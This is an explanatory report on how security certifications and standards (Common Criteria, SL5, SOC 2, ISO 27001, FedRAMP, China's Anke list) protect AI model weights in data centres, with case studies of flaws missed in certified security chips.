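If a product's certificate is based on the assumption that administrators are honest, the data centre operator is usually responsible for making sure they are. For example, the laboratory that tested xFusion's management firmware did not visit the buildings where customers installed the servers, so it could not check the certificate's assumptions about those buildings. *Baseline Security Controls*, a catalogue from the US research organisation RAND, lists privileged operators among the parts of an AI system that need controls, because their access and decisions directly affect the system's security.

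Customers who rent the machines take on some of the security duties. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a 2026 draft from NIST, SP 800-239. The draft divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, with most emphasis on the operator. Only the operator can lock the server room, but the model's owner can decide which machines receive the decryption key, and a tenant has to make sure that its own software doesn't leak the weights.

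The table restates six common assumptions as duties. The ban on remote access to root, the account with full power over a machine, and the requirement to protect logs come from a specification by the European standards body ETSI, which Help Net Security summarises in *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026). The evidence column is illustrative.

| Assumption | Operator's control | Evidence an assessor would want |
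|---|---|---|
| Administrators are trustworthy | Two people approve every operation on weights or their keys, and nobody can log in remotely as root | Approvals matched against the record of key releases, and a trial in which one administrator acts alone and fails |
| Only authorised people can touch the hardware | Guards, interlocking doors and escorts for visitors | Door records matched against work orders, and an attempted entry by a tester |
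| Confidential mode is on and debugging is off | An approved configuration, with automatic checks of every server | Signed attestation reports from the whole fleet, with a list of exceptions |
| The management network is separate | No route to the management controllers from tenants' machines or the internet | Network scans from both places |
| Nobody has altered the firmware | Secure boot and signed updates | Firmware fingerprints, and an attempt to load unsigned firmware on a spare server |
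| Someone will notice misuse | Logs that administrators cannot edit | A trial in which an administrator tries to delete an entry |

The last column omits written policies because they show only what managers intended. Comparing door records with work orders provides better evidence, since a dishonest technician would have to falsify both.

### The SL5 Standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* goes much further than this table. Its name comes from a five-level scale that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed in a 2024 RAND report on the theft of model weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

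| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, wrote the standard. Version 0.1, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), is labelled a "preliminary draft", dated March 2026, and was published as a paper in May. The task force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that AI companies, data centre operators and chip providers take part in the project. In the draft, it thanks OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the draft.

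The defences are meant to stop an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of published research, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. No Common Criteria certificate covers such an attacker. The attack would score 27 points on the Common Criteria scale for time and expertise alone, so it could defeat a product that passes at AVA_VAN.5.

The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many controls in the catalogue have blanks for each organisation to fill in. Control IA-3, for instance, requires an organisation to authenticate devices of its choosing before they connect. The overlay fills the blank with AI accelerators that handle protected weights, and adds that they must authenticate one another without relying on the host. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a company that met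 all of it would still need many other controls to reach SL5.

Contracts to buy accelerators must require six features: a root of trust with a built-in identity, memory isolation that the accelerator itself controls, encrypted links between accelerators, checks on the code that runs, attestation, and protection against tampering. Current products do not meet all of these requirements. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on the host processor's protections, a dependence that TEE.fail exploited. They also want defences against a compromised host that combines individually permitted operations to leak data, and current accelerators lack these defences.

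Before accepting accelerators, the buyer tests a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs, and that the device rejects unsigned firmware. These tests are sensible for finding design faults, but a sample is unlikely to include one deliberately altered chip. The draft gives no sample size, and the underlying NIST control lets the buyer's own staff run the tests. The standard sets no FIPS 140-3 validation level for accelerators, although for the encryptors that connect different sites it requires validation at Level 3 or above and two devices from different suppliers in series.

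**Physical enclosures.** Computers leak radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. Racks that handle protected weights must therefore weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, which leaves one ten-billionth of the power. The racks stand in windowless, shielded rooms with interlocking doors, modelled on US intelligence facilities. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, which is meant to prevent a technician from spending a few hours alone with the hardware and installing an interposer.

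**Access to weights.** Model weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a network with no outside connections. Only tested and signed code runs there, and two people must authorise sensitive operations. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so copying a model would take too long even for an undetected thief.

The draft does not specify the speed limit. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, contains 8 × 10^12 bits. A thief would need about 93 days to copy it at one megabit per second, and about two and a half years at 100 kilobits per second. But 100 kilobits per second is only 12,500 characters of plain text a second, enough for about 60 users who each receive 200 characters a second. That might suit a company that uses a model mainly for its own research, which is the standard's main use case, but it would be far too slow for a popular chatbot.

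Searches in early December 2026 found no organisation that had been assessed against the standard. If a company did adopt it, its own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the building. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It probably gives an outside customer little, because whoever accredits the building works for the company making the claim.

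Some assessments against RAND's scale seem to exist. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters said it could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies given in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said defence against state-backed attackers needed more investment, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection. Without the assessors' names, the assessment dates or the sites examined, a customer can't treat the rating like a certificate. RAND (2024) presented the levels as guidelines and explicitly not as part of a compliance regime.

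### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP

Cloud customers are more likely to receive one of three older kinds of assurance. A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, measured against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, and it requires controls from SP 800-53, according to Mondaq. All three apply to an organisation or a service, whereas the Common Criteria apply to a product.

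| Assessment | Who sets the controls | Date or period | Hardware testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The vendor, or the authors of a protection profile | One version, tested before a stated date | Can be deep, including physical attacks |
| SOC 2 | The company, to meet the AICPA's criteria | Type 1 covers a date. Type 2 covers a period, often 3 to 12 months | Normally none |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company, after assessing its own risks and checking its choices against the standard's list | Audit visits, normally yearly during a three-year certificate | Normally none |
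| FedRAMP | The US government, from SP 800-53 | An initial assessment, then continuing scans and yearly reassessment | Scans and attacks on the running service, but chips are normally out of reach |
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | The SL5 Task Force, with some blanks left to the company | Checks before acceptance, then continuous attestation | The buyer tests a sample of accelerators |

A company assessed under SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 has some freedom to choose what is assessed, like a vendor that writes its own security target. It can limit the scope to one service, or leave out the data centre because another firm runs it. Customers should therefore read the system description before the auditor's opinion. *Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends confirming that the assessors are independent and that the scope fits the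 provider's actual role. It also recommends reassessment at least once a year and after significant changes.

### A sound accelerator with its protection switched off

Suppose a provider runs 1,000 H100 servers and promises that confidential mode is always on. A technician switches it off on eight servers to investigate a slow program and forgets to switch it back on. A colleague notices 30 days later. In the meantime, any administrator on those hosts could have read the weights in GPU memory. The accelerators worked as designed throughout, and their certificates remained accurate.

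A Common Criteria laboratory would not have caught the mistake, because it tested its own samples with the mode on. An ISO/IEC 27001 auditor visiting on a random day of the year would have had a 30/365 chance, or about 8%, of arriving while the fault existed. If the auditor then inspected 20 of the 1,000 servers, the chance of including at least one of the eight would be about 15%, which makes the combined chance roughly 1%. The auditor would also probably ask to see the procedure for changing settings instead of the settings themselves.

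A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers every day of the period, but auditors usually check only a sample of the records. If the technician's change was one of 500 that the provider recorded that year, a sample of 25 would have a 5% chance of including it. If the technician never recorded the change, no sample would include it. The audit is more useful if the provider has promised to scan every server daily. The auditor can then check that the scans ran and that staff acted on the alarms, which gives customers a reason to rely on the scans to catch the fault.

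FedRAMP's regular scans might have found the eight servers within a month if someone had added the GPU's mode to the list of settings to check. The SL5 Standard addresses the fault most directly, because it requires continuous verification of attestation, with logs that reveal tampering. A customer could also have protected itself by refusing to release the key to any server that failed attestation.

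A stolen administrator account is harder to catch this way. The thief can leave confidential mode on, so every server still passes, and get the key through the key service if that service runs under the stolen account. The SL5 rule that two people must authorise operations on weights would block this, unless the thief had also stolen a second authorised person's account. A SOC 2 auditor could test whether the provider had enforced such a rule during the audit period, but only if the provider had included it in its controls.

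### Cost, speed and the deadline for chip design

Companies have good reasons to resist the strictest controls. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that operators could build Level 5 facilities for running trained models today with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for most other work. Training is harder still, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under their rules, since large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media.

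Security work can also delay training. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that outsiders saw neither the original schedule nor the test for when the security work is finished. It also quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

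The counter-argument is that a chip's designer can't add memory isolation or a root of trust after tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. If a new accelerator takes three years from early design to delivery, a buyer who first asks for these features in 2028 won't get them until 2031. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. By comparison, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that RAND expects organisations to be able to introduce in six to 12 months.

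This argument strongly supports ordering the hardware early, but gives only weak support for adopting every SL5 restriction now. A company can buy accelerators with better isolation and keep its present working methods until the threat justifies stricter ones. Two-person approval needs no new chips and could start almost immediately, but shielded rooms have to be included in the building plans.

Ordering security features early can also be risky. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether checks on sequences of operations will work for ordinary training and research, so a chipmaker that built one version into its chips might slow every customer for little benefit. Encrypted links and signed firmware are safer to order because products already have them. A trial of the less proven features would be more useful than another draft. In August 2026 IFP, a US think tank, recommended that government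 agencies agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and build a prototype in a government facility. If the agencies published the prototype's costs and delays, AI companies could decide what to order before the next chip design is final.

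## How reliable certificates have been and who controls the evaluators

Too few AI accelerators have been certified to show whether certification works, but security chips provide better evidence. These small processors hold secret keys in passports, bank cards and computers, and laboratories have evaluated them under the Common Criteria for more than 20 years. Researchers have still found serious flaws in chips that passed evaluation. The table describes three of these flaws. A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that acts as a computer's root of trust.

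| | ROCA (2017) | TPM-FAIL (2019) | EUCLEAK (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Infineon's cryptographic library, used in its own chips and other companies' cards | A TPM from STMicroelectronics | Infineon's cryptographic library |
| Certificates | EAL4 for TPMs, EAL5+ for some other devices | EAL4+ | AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs, AVA_VAN.5 for other chips |
| Flaw | The library generated keys that outsiders could work out | The time taken to sign a message gave clues to the key | The chip's radio emissions revealed the same kind of timing clue |
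| Time undetected | At least five years | About a year after certification | About 14 years |
| Inside the evaluated scope? | Yes, though the rules may not have required evaluators to look for it | Yes, explicitly | Yes |

### How laboratories missed three flaws

An RSA key pair is generated from two large, secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and anyone who can recover the primes from it can forge the owner's signature. Infineon's library chose primes with a shortcut called "Fast Prime". The shortcut gave the primes a specific structure, according to *ROCA*, a page by CRoCS, the Czech research group that found the flaw. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* reports that the researchers estimated breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 50 years on one processor, or a month on 600.

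*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) points to two certificates that list the exact version of the faulty library, so the library was clearly part of the evaluated product. But the Common Criteria methodology excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from the vulnerability analysis, so an evaluator could have classed Fast Prime as an algorithm and checked only that the chip carried it out correctly.

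The ROCA flaw spread because other products reused the library. The sec-certs software links 16 certificates directly to ROCA and finds another 119 that refer to those 16. In June 2017 a memo to EU members named two affected products, but Estonia's government did not realise that its national identity cards had the same flaw. It learned this in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could vote online with those cards. An accelerator vendor that reuses a certified security block could inherit a flaw in the same way.

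TPM-FAIL involved a different signature method, ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k. The signature is a pair (r, s) with s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n, where h is the message's digital fingerprint, d is the private key and n is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this equation to get the private key, d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n.

Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues found in *TPM-FAIL* that the STMicroelectronics chip signed faster when the nonce k began with several zeros. They picked out the fast signatures and combined the partial information these gave about k, recovering the key from fewer than 40,000 signatures in 80 minutes. The chip's protection profile explicitly requires resistance to timing attacks, which makes this the hardest of the three failures to excuse. STMicroelectronics announced firmware updates for the affected products in *Information on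 ECDSA signature generation*, and the researchers confirmed that an updated chip resisted their attack.

Roche (2024, *EUCLEAK*) found a timing flaw in the step where Infineon's library calculates k⁻¹. An attacker can get the key by recording the chip's emissions with a nearby probe for a few minutes, then computing for about a day. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey 5Ci, a small device for logging in to websites. He counts about 80 evaluations that missed the flaw, and his breakdown by chip family adds up to 77, plus 27 rounds of certificate maintenance.

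Evaluators even had a published hint from 2019, when Moghimi and colleagues reported that an Infineon TPM took varying amounts of time to make ECDSA signatures, although they found no way to exploit this. At AVA_VAN.3 and above, evaluators are supposed to search academic research.

It is debatable whether EUCLEAK broke the chips' security claims. On the general Common Criteria scale, Roche's project scores 19 points for lasting about two years, 6 for expertise, 4 for specialised equipment and 1 for brief access. The total of 30 is beyond High, so a chip with this flaw could still pass at AVA_VAN.5. But Roche worked in short bursts with long pauses. If his work added up to three months, the time would score 10 and the total would be 21, so the chip would fail. These totals are only illustrations because smart-card evaluators have their own scoring table. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*,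 some products certified by Germany's BSI met the criteria only with updated software and needed new certificates.

Nobody could have learned about ROCA, TPM-FAIL or EUCLEAK by reading the scope of a certificate. Other failures arise because the certified boundary is narrow, and a careful reader can see that risk in the certificate. Anderson and Fuloria's *Certification and Evaluation* describes one such case, the IBM 4758, which was the first device to reach Level 4 under FIPS 140. Researchers extracted keys from it by attacking its software, which the certificate did not cover.

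### What statistics on certified products can show

These three cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they don't show how often certification fails. Janovsky and colleagues, two of whom also helped discover ROCA, collected records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software compared each product's vendor, name and version with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known flaws. It found at least one listed flaw for 88 active certificates (5.4%) and 274 archived ones (7.4%).

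The researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand, and 89% were correct. Missing matches are a bigger problem, because only 684 certificates (13%) matched any product in the database, and the software could not have found a flaw for the other 87%. Of the 684, 362 (53%) had a known flaw. That percentage is probably too high, because many products enter the database only after somebody reports a flaw in them. Neither 7% nor 53% is a good estimate of the true share.

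The coverage is especially poor for smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the database. The software found only two distinct flaws in the whole category, and the researchers excluded smart cards from the rest of their analysis. sec-certs links no known flaws to NVIDIA's vehicle hypervisor, but it also found no matching product in the database, so the lack of recorded flaws is almost no evidence that the hypervisor is secure.

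About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified. The other 41% were public beforehand. Some of these may not be failures by the laboratory, because the vendor could have fixed the flaw before the evaluation, or the evaluation could have excluded the affected part of the product. The software can't distinguish these cases from real failures.

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products with stricter evaluations had fewer or milder flaws. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The grade of vulnerability analysis had a correlation of −0.08 with the number of flaws and −0.34 with their average severity. So products with stricter analysis tended to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. The researchers call the link with severity strong, but a correlation of −0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation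 in rank. The link could also reflect the kinds of product that vendors submit at each grade.

Counts of known flaws can't show whether certification helps or harms, because they depend on how hard people look. Suppose a certified chip with 10 flaws is used in millions of passports, so researchers study it closely and find five. An obscure uncertified chip has 40 flaws, but researchers find only two. The certified chip would have the worse record despite having a quarter as many flaws. The database also omits flaws that laboratories found and vendors fixed before certification, though finding and fixing these is the main benefit of an evaluation.

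A fairer test would give teams of attackers equal time and money to break similar certified and uncertified products, without telling them which was which. Another would compare the number of flaws in the version a vendor first submitted with the number in the version that passed. Laboratories already have much of the evidence for the second test, but they keep it confidential.

The sec-certs data are more useful for studying what happens after certification. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year. Only two of those covered a product with a known flaw, so public flaws seem to be an uncommon reason for ending a certificate early. They also read 25 maintenance updates for products with known flaws. One update came three years after certification and fixed three flaws that had been public before the product passed. In several others, flaws were dismissed as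 outside the evaluated scope, and the reasons appeared only in a confidential report.

### Why vendors' money matters

Anderson had argued in an earlier paper, *Why Information Security is Hard*, that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses. Anderson and Fuloria apply this idea to certification, starting with economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 100 used cars for sale, half worth $2,000 and half worth $1,000. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they won't pay more than about $1,500. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, and soon almost every car on the market is a bad one. Certification is meant to prevent this by letting buyers recognise a good product.

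Under the Common Criteria, the vendor usually chooses and pays the laboratory. A vendor that wants a quick certificate has a reason to pick the least demanding laboratory, which gives laboratories competing for its business a reason to demand less. Moore calls this "test-shopping" in a set of lecture slides titled *Economics*.

Laboratories could have a strong financial incentive to be lenient. Suppose a strict laboratory would lose five future evaluations from one vendor, worth $300,000 each. If a lenient laboratory has a 5% chance that somebody later exposes its poor work, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million to outweigh the $1.5 million of lost business. A laboratory can be lenient just by ending its search for flaws sooner, without deliberately ignoring any.

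Governments can have bad incentives too. Anderson and Fuloria describe a dispute in the late 1990s over digital tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been at the wheel. Britain and Germany considered the French proposals insecure. France wrote a protection profile that suited its industry and had a British laboratory evaluate it. Challenging the result would have undermined confidence in Britain's own laboratories, so the British government let the proposals through.

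A certificate can attract dishonest companies if it costs them less than behaving better would. Moore reports a study of TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, in which 5.4% of the sites with the seal distributed spam or malicious software, compared with 2.5% of all sites. TRUSTe was a much lighter check than a Common Criteria evaluation, so the figures don't apply to chips, but they do illustrate the risk.

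### How well the safeguards work

To be accredited, laboratories have to show that they are competent and follow the methodology, and they can lose their licences. In 2009, Anderson and Fuloria knew of no laboratory that had lost one, even when many flaws later emerged in products it had passed. That evidence is old, but a laboratory is unlikely to fear losing its licence if it knows of no other laboratory that has.

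Government oversight has clearer effects. In the review *SoK*, Patel (2026), a former laboratory evaluator, quotes the revision history of one security target: "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs". The vendor had widened the scope of the evaluation because the certification body objected to it. Patel also describes how evaluators find that a product supports nine encryption options when its vendor claimed twelve, or accepts a digital certificate that it should reject. The vendor then has to correct the product or the claim. This is evidence that laboratories do more than approve whatever they receive, although Patel worked at only one laboratory, between 2019 and 2021, and gives no failure rates.

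Repeat testing has been less effective than the number of tests might suggest. If each of the 77 Infineon evaluations had independently had a 10% chance of finding the EUCLEAK flaw, the chance of all of them missing it, as they did, would have been about 0.03% (0.9^77). It is likely both that each evaluation's chance of finding the flaw was far lower and that the evaluations tended to miss the same things. Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product, and later evaluations can reuse earlier evidence.

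Outside laboratories can at least repeat an attack once someone has published it. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how NCC Group accepted a request in late 2024 to reproduce EUCLEAK. Such work tests whether a published result is reliable, but it doesn't replace the original search for flaws.

A laboratory's reputation should also encourage careful work, provided that buyers know which laboratory did each evaluation. Certification reports normally name the laboratory, but in one case British banks described their card terminals as "Common Criteria Evaluated" and kept the laboratory's name secret. Under the terminals' protection profile, tampering should have cost at least $25,000, but researchers found it trivial. The British authority disclaimed responsibility because the terminals had no Common Criteria certificate. Patel describes an attack on a certified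 card terminal that needed only a small hole in the case and a paperclip.

The laboratories have a real conflict of interest, but it may not explain every flaw they missed. Roche describes them as highly skilled, and he needed two years, two products and several failed attempts to complete his attack. A laboratory with a few weeks could have missed the flaw even if it had no interest in pleasing Infineon. Laboratories with more independence would still need enough time to do the work.

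### China's approval of nine AI chips

In May 2026 China approved nine domestic AI chips under a state security scheme called Anke. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list*, which cites the South China Morning Post, says the approvals created a new category for AI training and inference chips. Two state bodies, the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Centre and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Centre, jointly issued the approvals, which are valid for three years.

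| Vendor | Approved chips |
|---|---|
| Huawei | Ascend 310 and Ascend 910 |
| Alibaba | Zhenwu M530 and M890 |
| Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads | One each |

Each chip had to pass tests under requirements called Anke V3.0. Tom's Hardware does not describe the tests, the assumed attacker or the firmware versions. The approvals are therefore evidence that two state bodies tested the chips and were satisfied, but not that an Ascend 910 prevents an administrator from reading model weights. The name "Ascend 910" also doesn't identify which chip was tested, since Huawei has sold several versions of it.

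The Anke list has a much clearer role in procurement, as a catalogue for government agencies, central state-owned companies and others covered by Xinchuang, China's campaign to replace foreign technology in sensitive systems. Submission is voluntary, so a chip missing from the list has not necessarily failed evaluation. Cambricon, a leading Chinese chipmaker, is absent, although the government added it to a separate Xinchuang procurement list in December 2025.

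State evaluation can stop vendors from choosing a lenient laboratory, but it also gives the evaluator's government an interest in the result. China wants alternatives to NVIDIA, whose H20 it had publicly questioned, and its agencies would have little to buy if no chips were approved. The government also has a strong reason to find serious flaws, because those agencies will put their own secrets on the chips. Outsiders can't tell which interest had more influence without seeing the criteria and results.

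Western schemes mix security and procurement as well. NIAP's list and FIPS validation give vendors access to US government markets, and a certificate can ease sales in the EU under the Cyber Resilience Act. Vendors may therefore want a certificate mainly for market access and choose the smallest claim that qualifies. An accelerator can also be missing from NIAP's list because no suitable profile exists, so its absence doesn't show that it is insecure.

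The main difference for a buyer is that Common Criteria schemes publish the security target and a certification report, so outsiders can see what the laboratory examined, though not all the tests. Foreign vendors can also take part, as xFusion did in obtaining a Dutch certificate, and members of the recognition arrangement accept some of one another's certificates. These rules make it harder to favour domestic companies, although the tachograph dispute shows that they don't prevent it.

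### Changing who chooses, pays and publishes

| Reform | Failure it addresses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer-funded tests | Vendors choose tests that their products will pass | Other buyers benefit without paying |
| Random assignment of laboratories | Vendors choose lenient laboratories | Few laboratories can test accelerators |
| Public test reports | Outsiders can't judge how thorough the work was | Vendors want to protect their designs |
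| Rewards for finding flaws | Nobody is paid to keep looking after certification | Difficult flaws can cost more to find than the reward |
| Testing by two countries | A government may favour its own industry | Vendors have to trust a rival country's laboratory |

Anderson and Fuloria preferred that buyers drive certification in industrial control systems, because the owners of factories and power plants bear the losses if an attack succeeds. Large AI companies are in a similar position, since they would lose their model weights. If ten of them shared a $500,000 evaluation, each would pay $50,000, less than the price of two accelerators at $30,000 each. The companies that pay should include tenants, because a cloud provider might otherwise leave attacks by its own administrators out of the evaluation.

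If the certification body chose a laboratory at random from those with the right skills, vendors could still pay for evaluations but couldn't reward leniency. With five laboratories to choose from each time, the chance of the same laboratory handling five evaluations in a row would be 1 in 625. Different people would then examine the product, which might have helped with EUCLEAK, though not if every laboratory had used the same methods. The certification body would also need to set minimum hours so that laboratories didn't save money by doing less work.

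Publishing evaluation reports is probably the best first step, because it doesn't require a new way to pay laboratories. Janovsky and colleagues recommend automated tests with open tools and published results, so that others can repeat them. A published graph of signing times from the STMicroelectronics chip might have led an outside researcher to TPM-FAIL much sooner. Laboratories could publish the attacks they tried, the hours they spent and the results, while leaving out circuit diagrams. Vendors can block publication under S.A.F.E., and they should not have that power.

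Rewards would suit flaws like EUCLEAK that take unusual persistence to find. Intel paid the TPM-FAIL researchers for three flaws in its own firmware TPM, and Google paid $600 for GPUBreach, but Roche's measuring equipment for EUCLEAK cost at least €10,000. A certification scheme could require each vendor to deposit, say, $1 million for as long as the certificate is valid, and pay it to anyone who breaks the certified claim. If the laboratory had to contribute part of its fee, it would also lose money when someone found a flaw it had missed. The claim would need to specify exactly what observation would refute it, or the payment would end in a dispute.

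Testing by two countries would be most useful where governments distrust each other, as they do over the H20. Laboratories in the US and China could each choose samples from the same shipment and run an agreed set of tests as well as their own. Baker and colleagues propose developing heavily reviewed, open-source designs for secure boot, confidential computing and protection against tampering. Both laboratories could read these designs without the vendor revealing its secrets to a rival state.

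Either government might still keep a flaw secret so that its intelligence agencies could use it. Requiring both laboratories to publish on the same day would make this riskier, because one laboratory might reveal a flaw that the other had left out.
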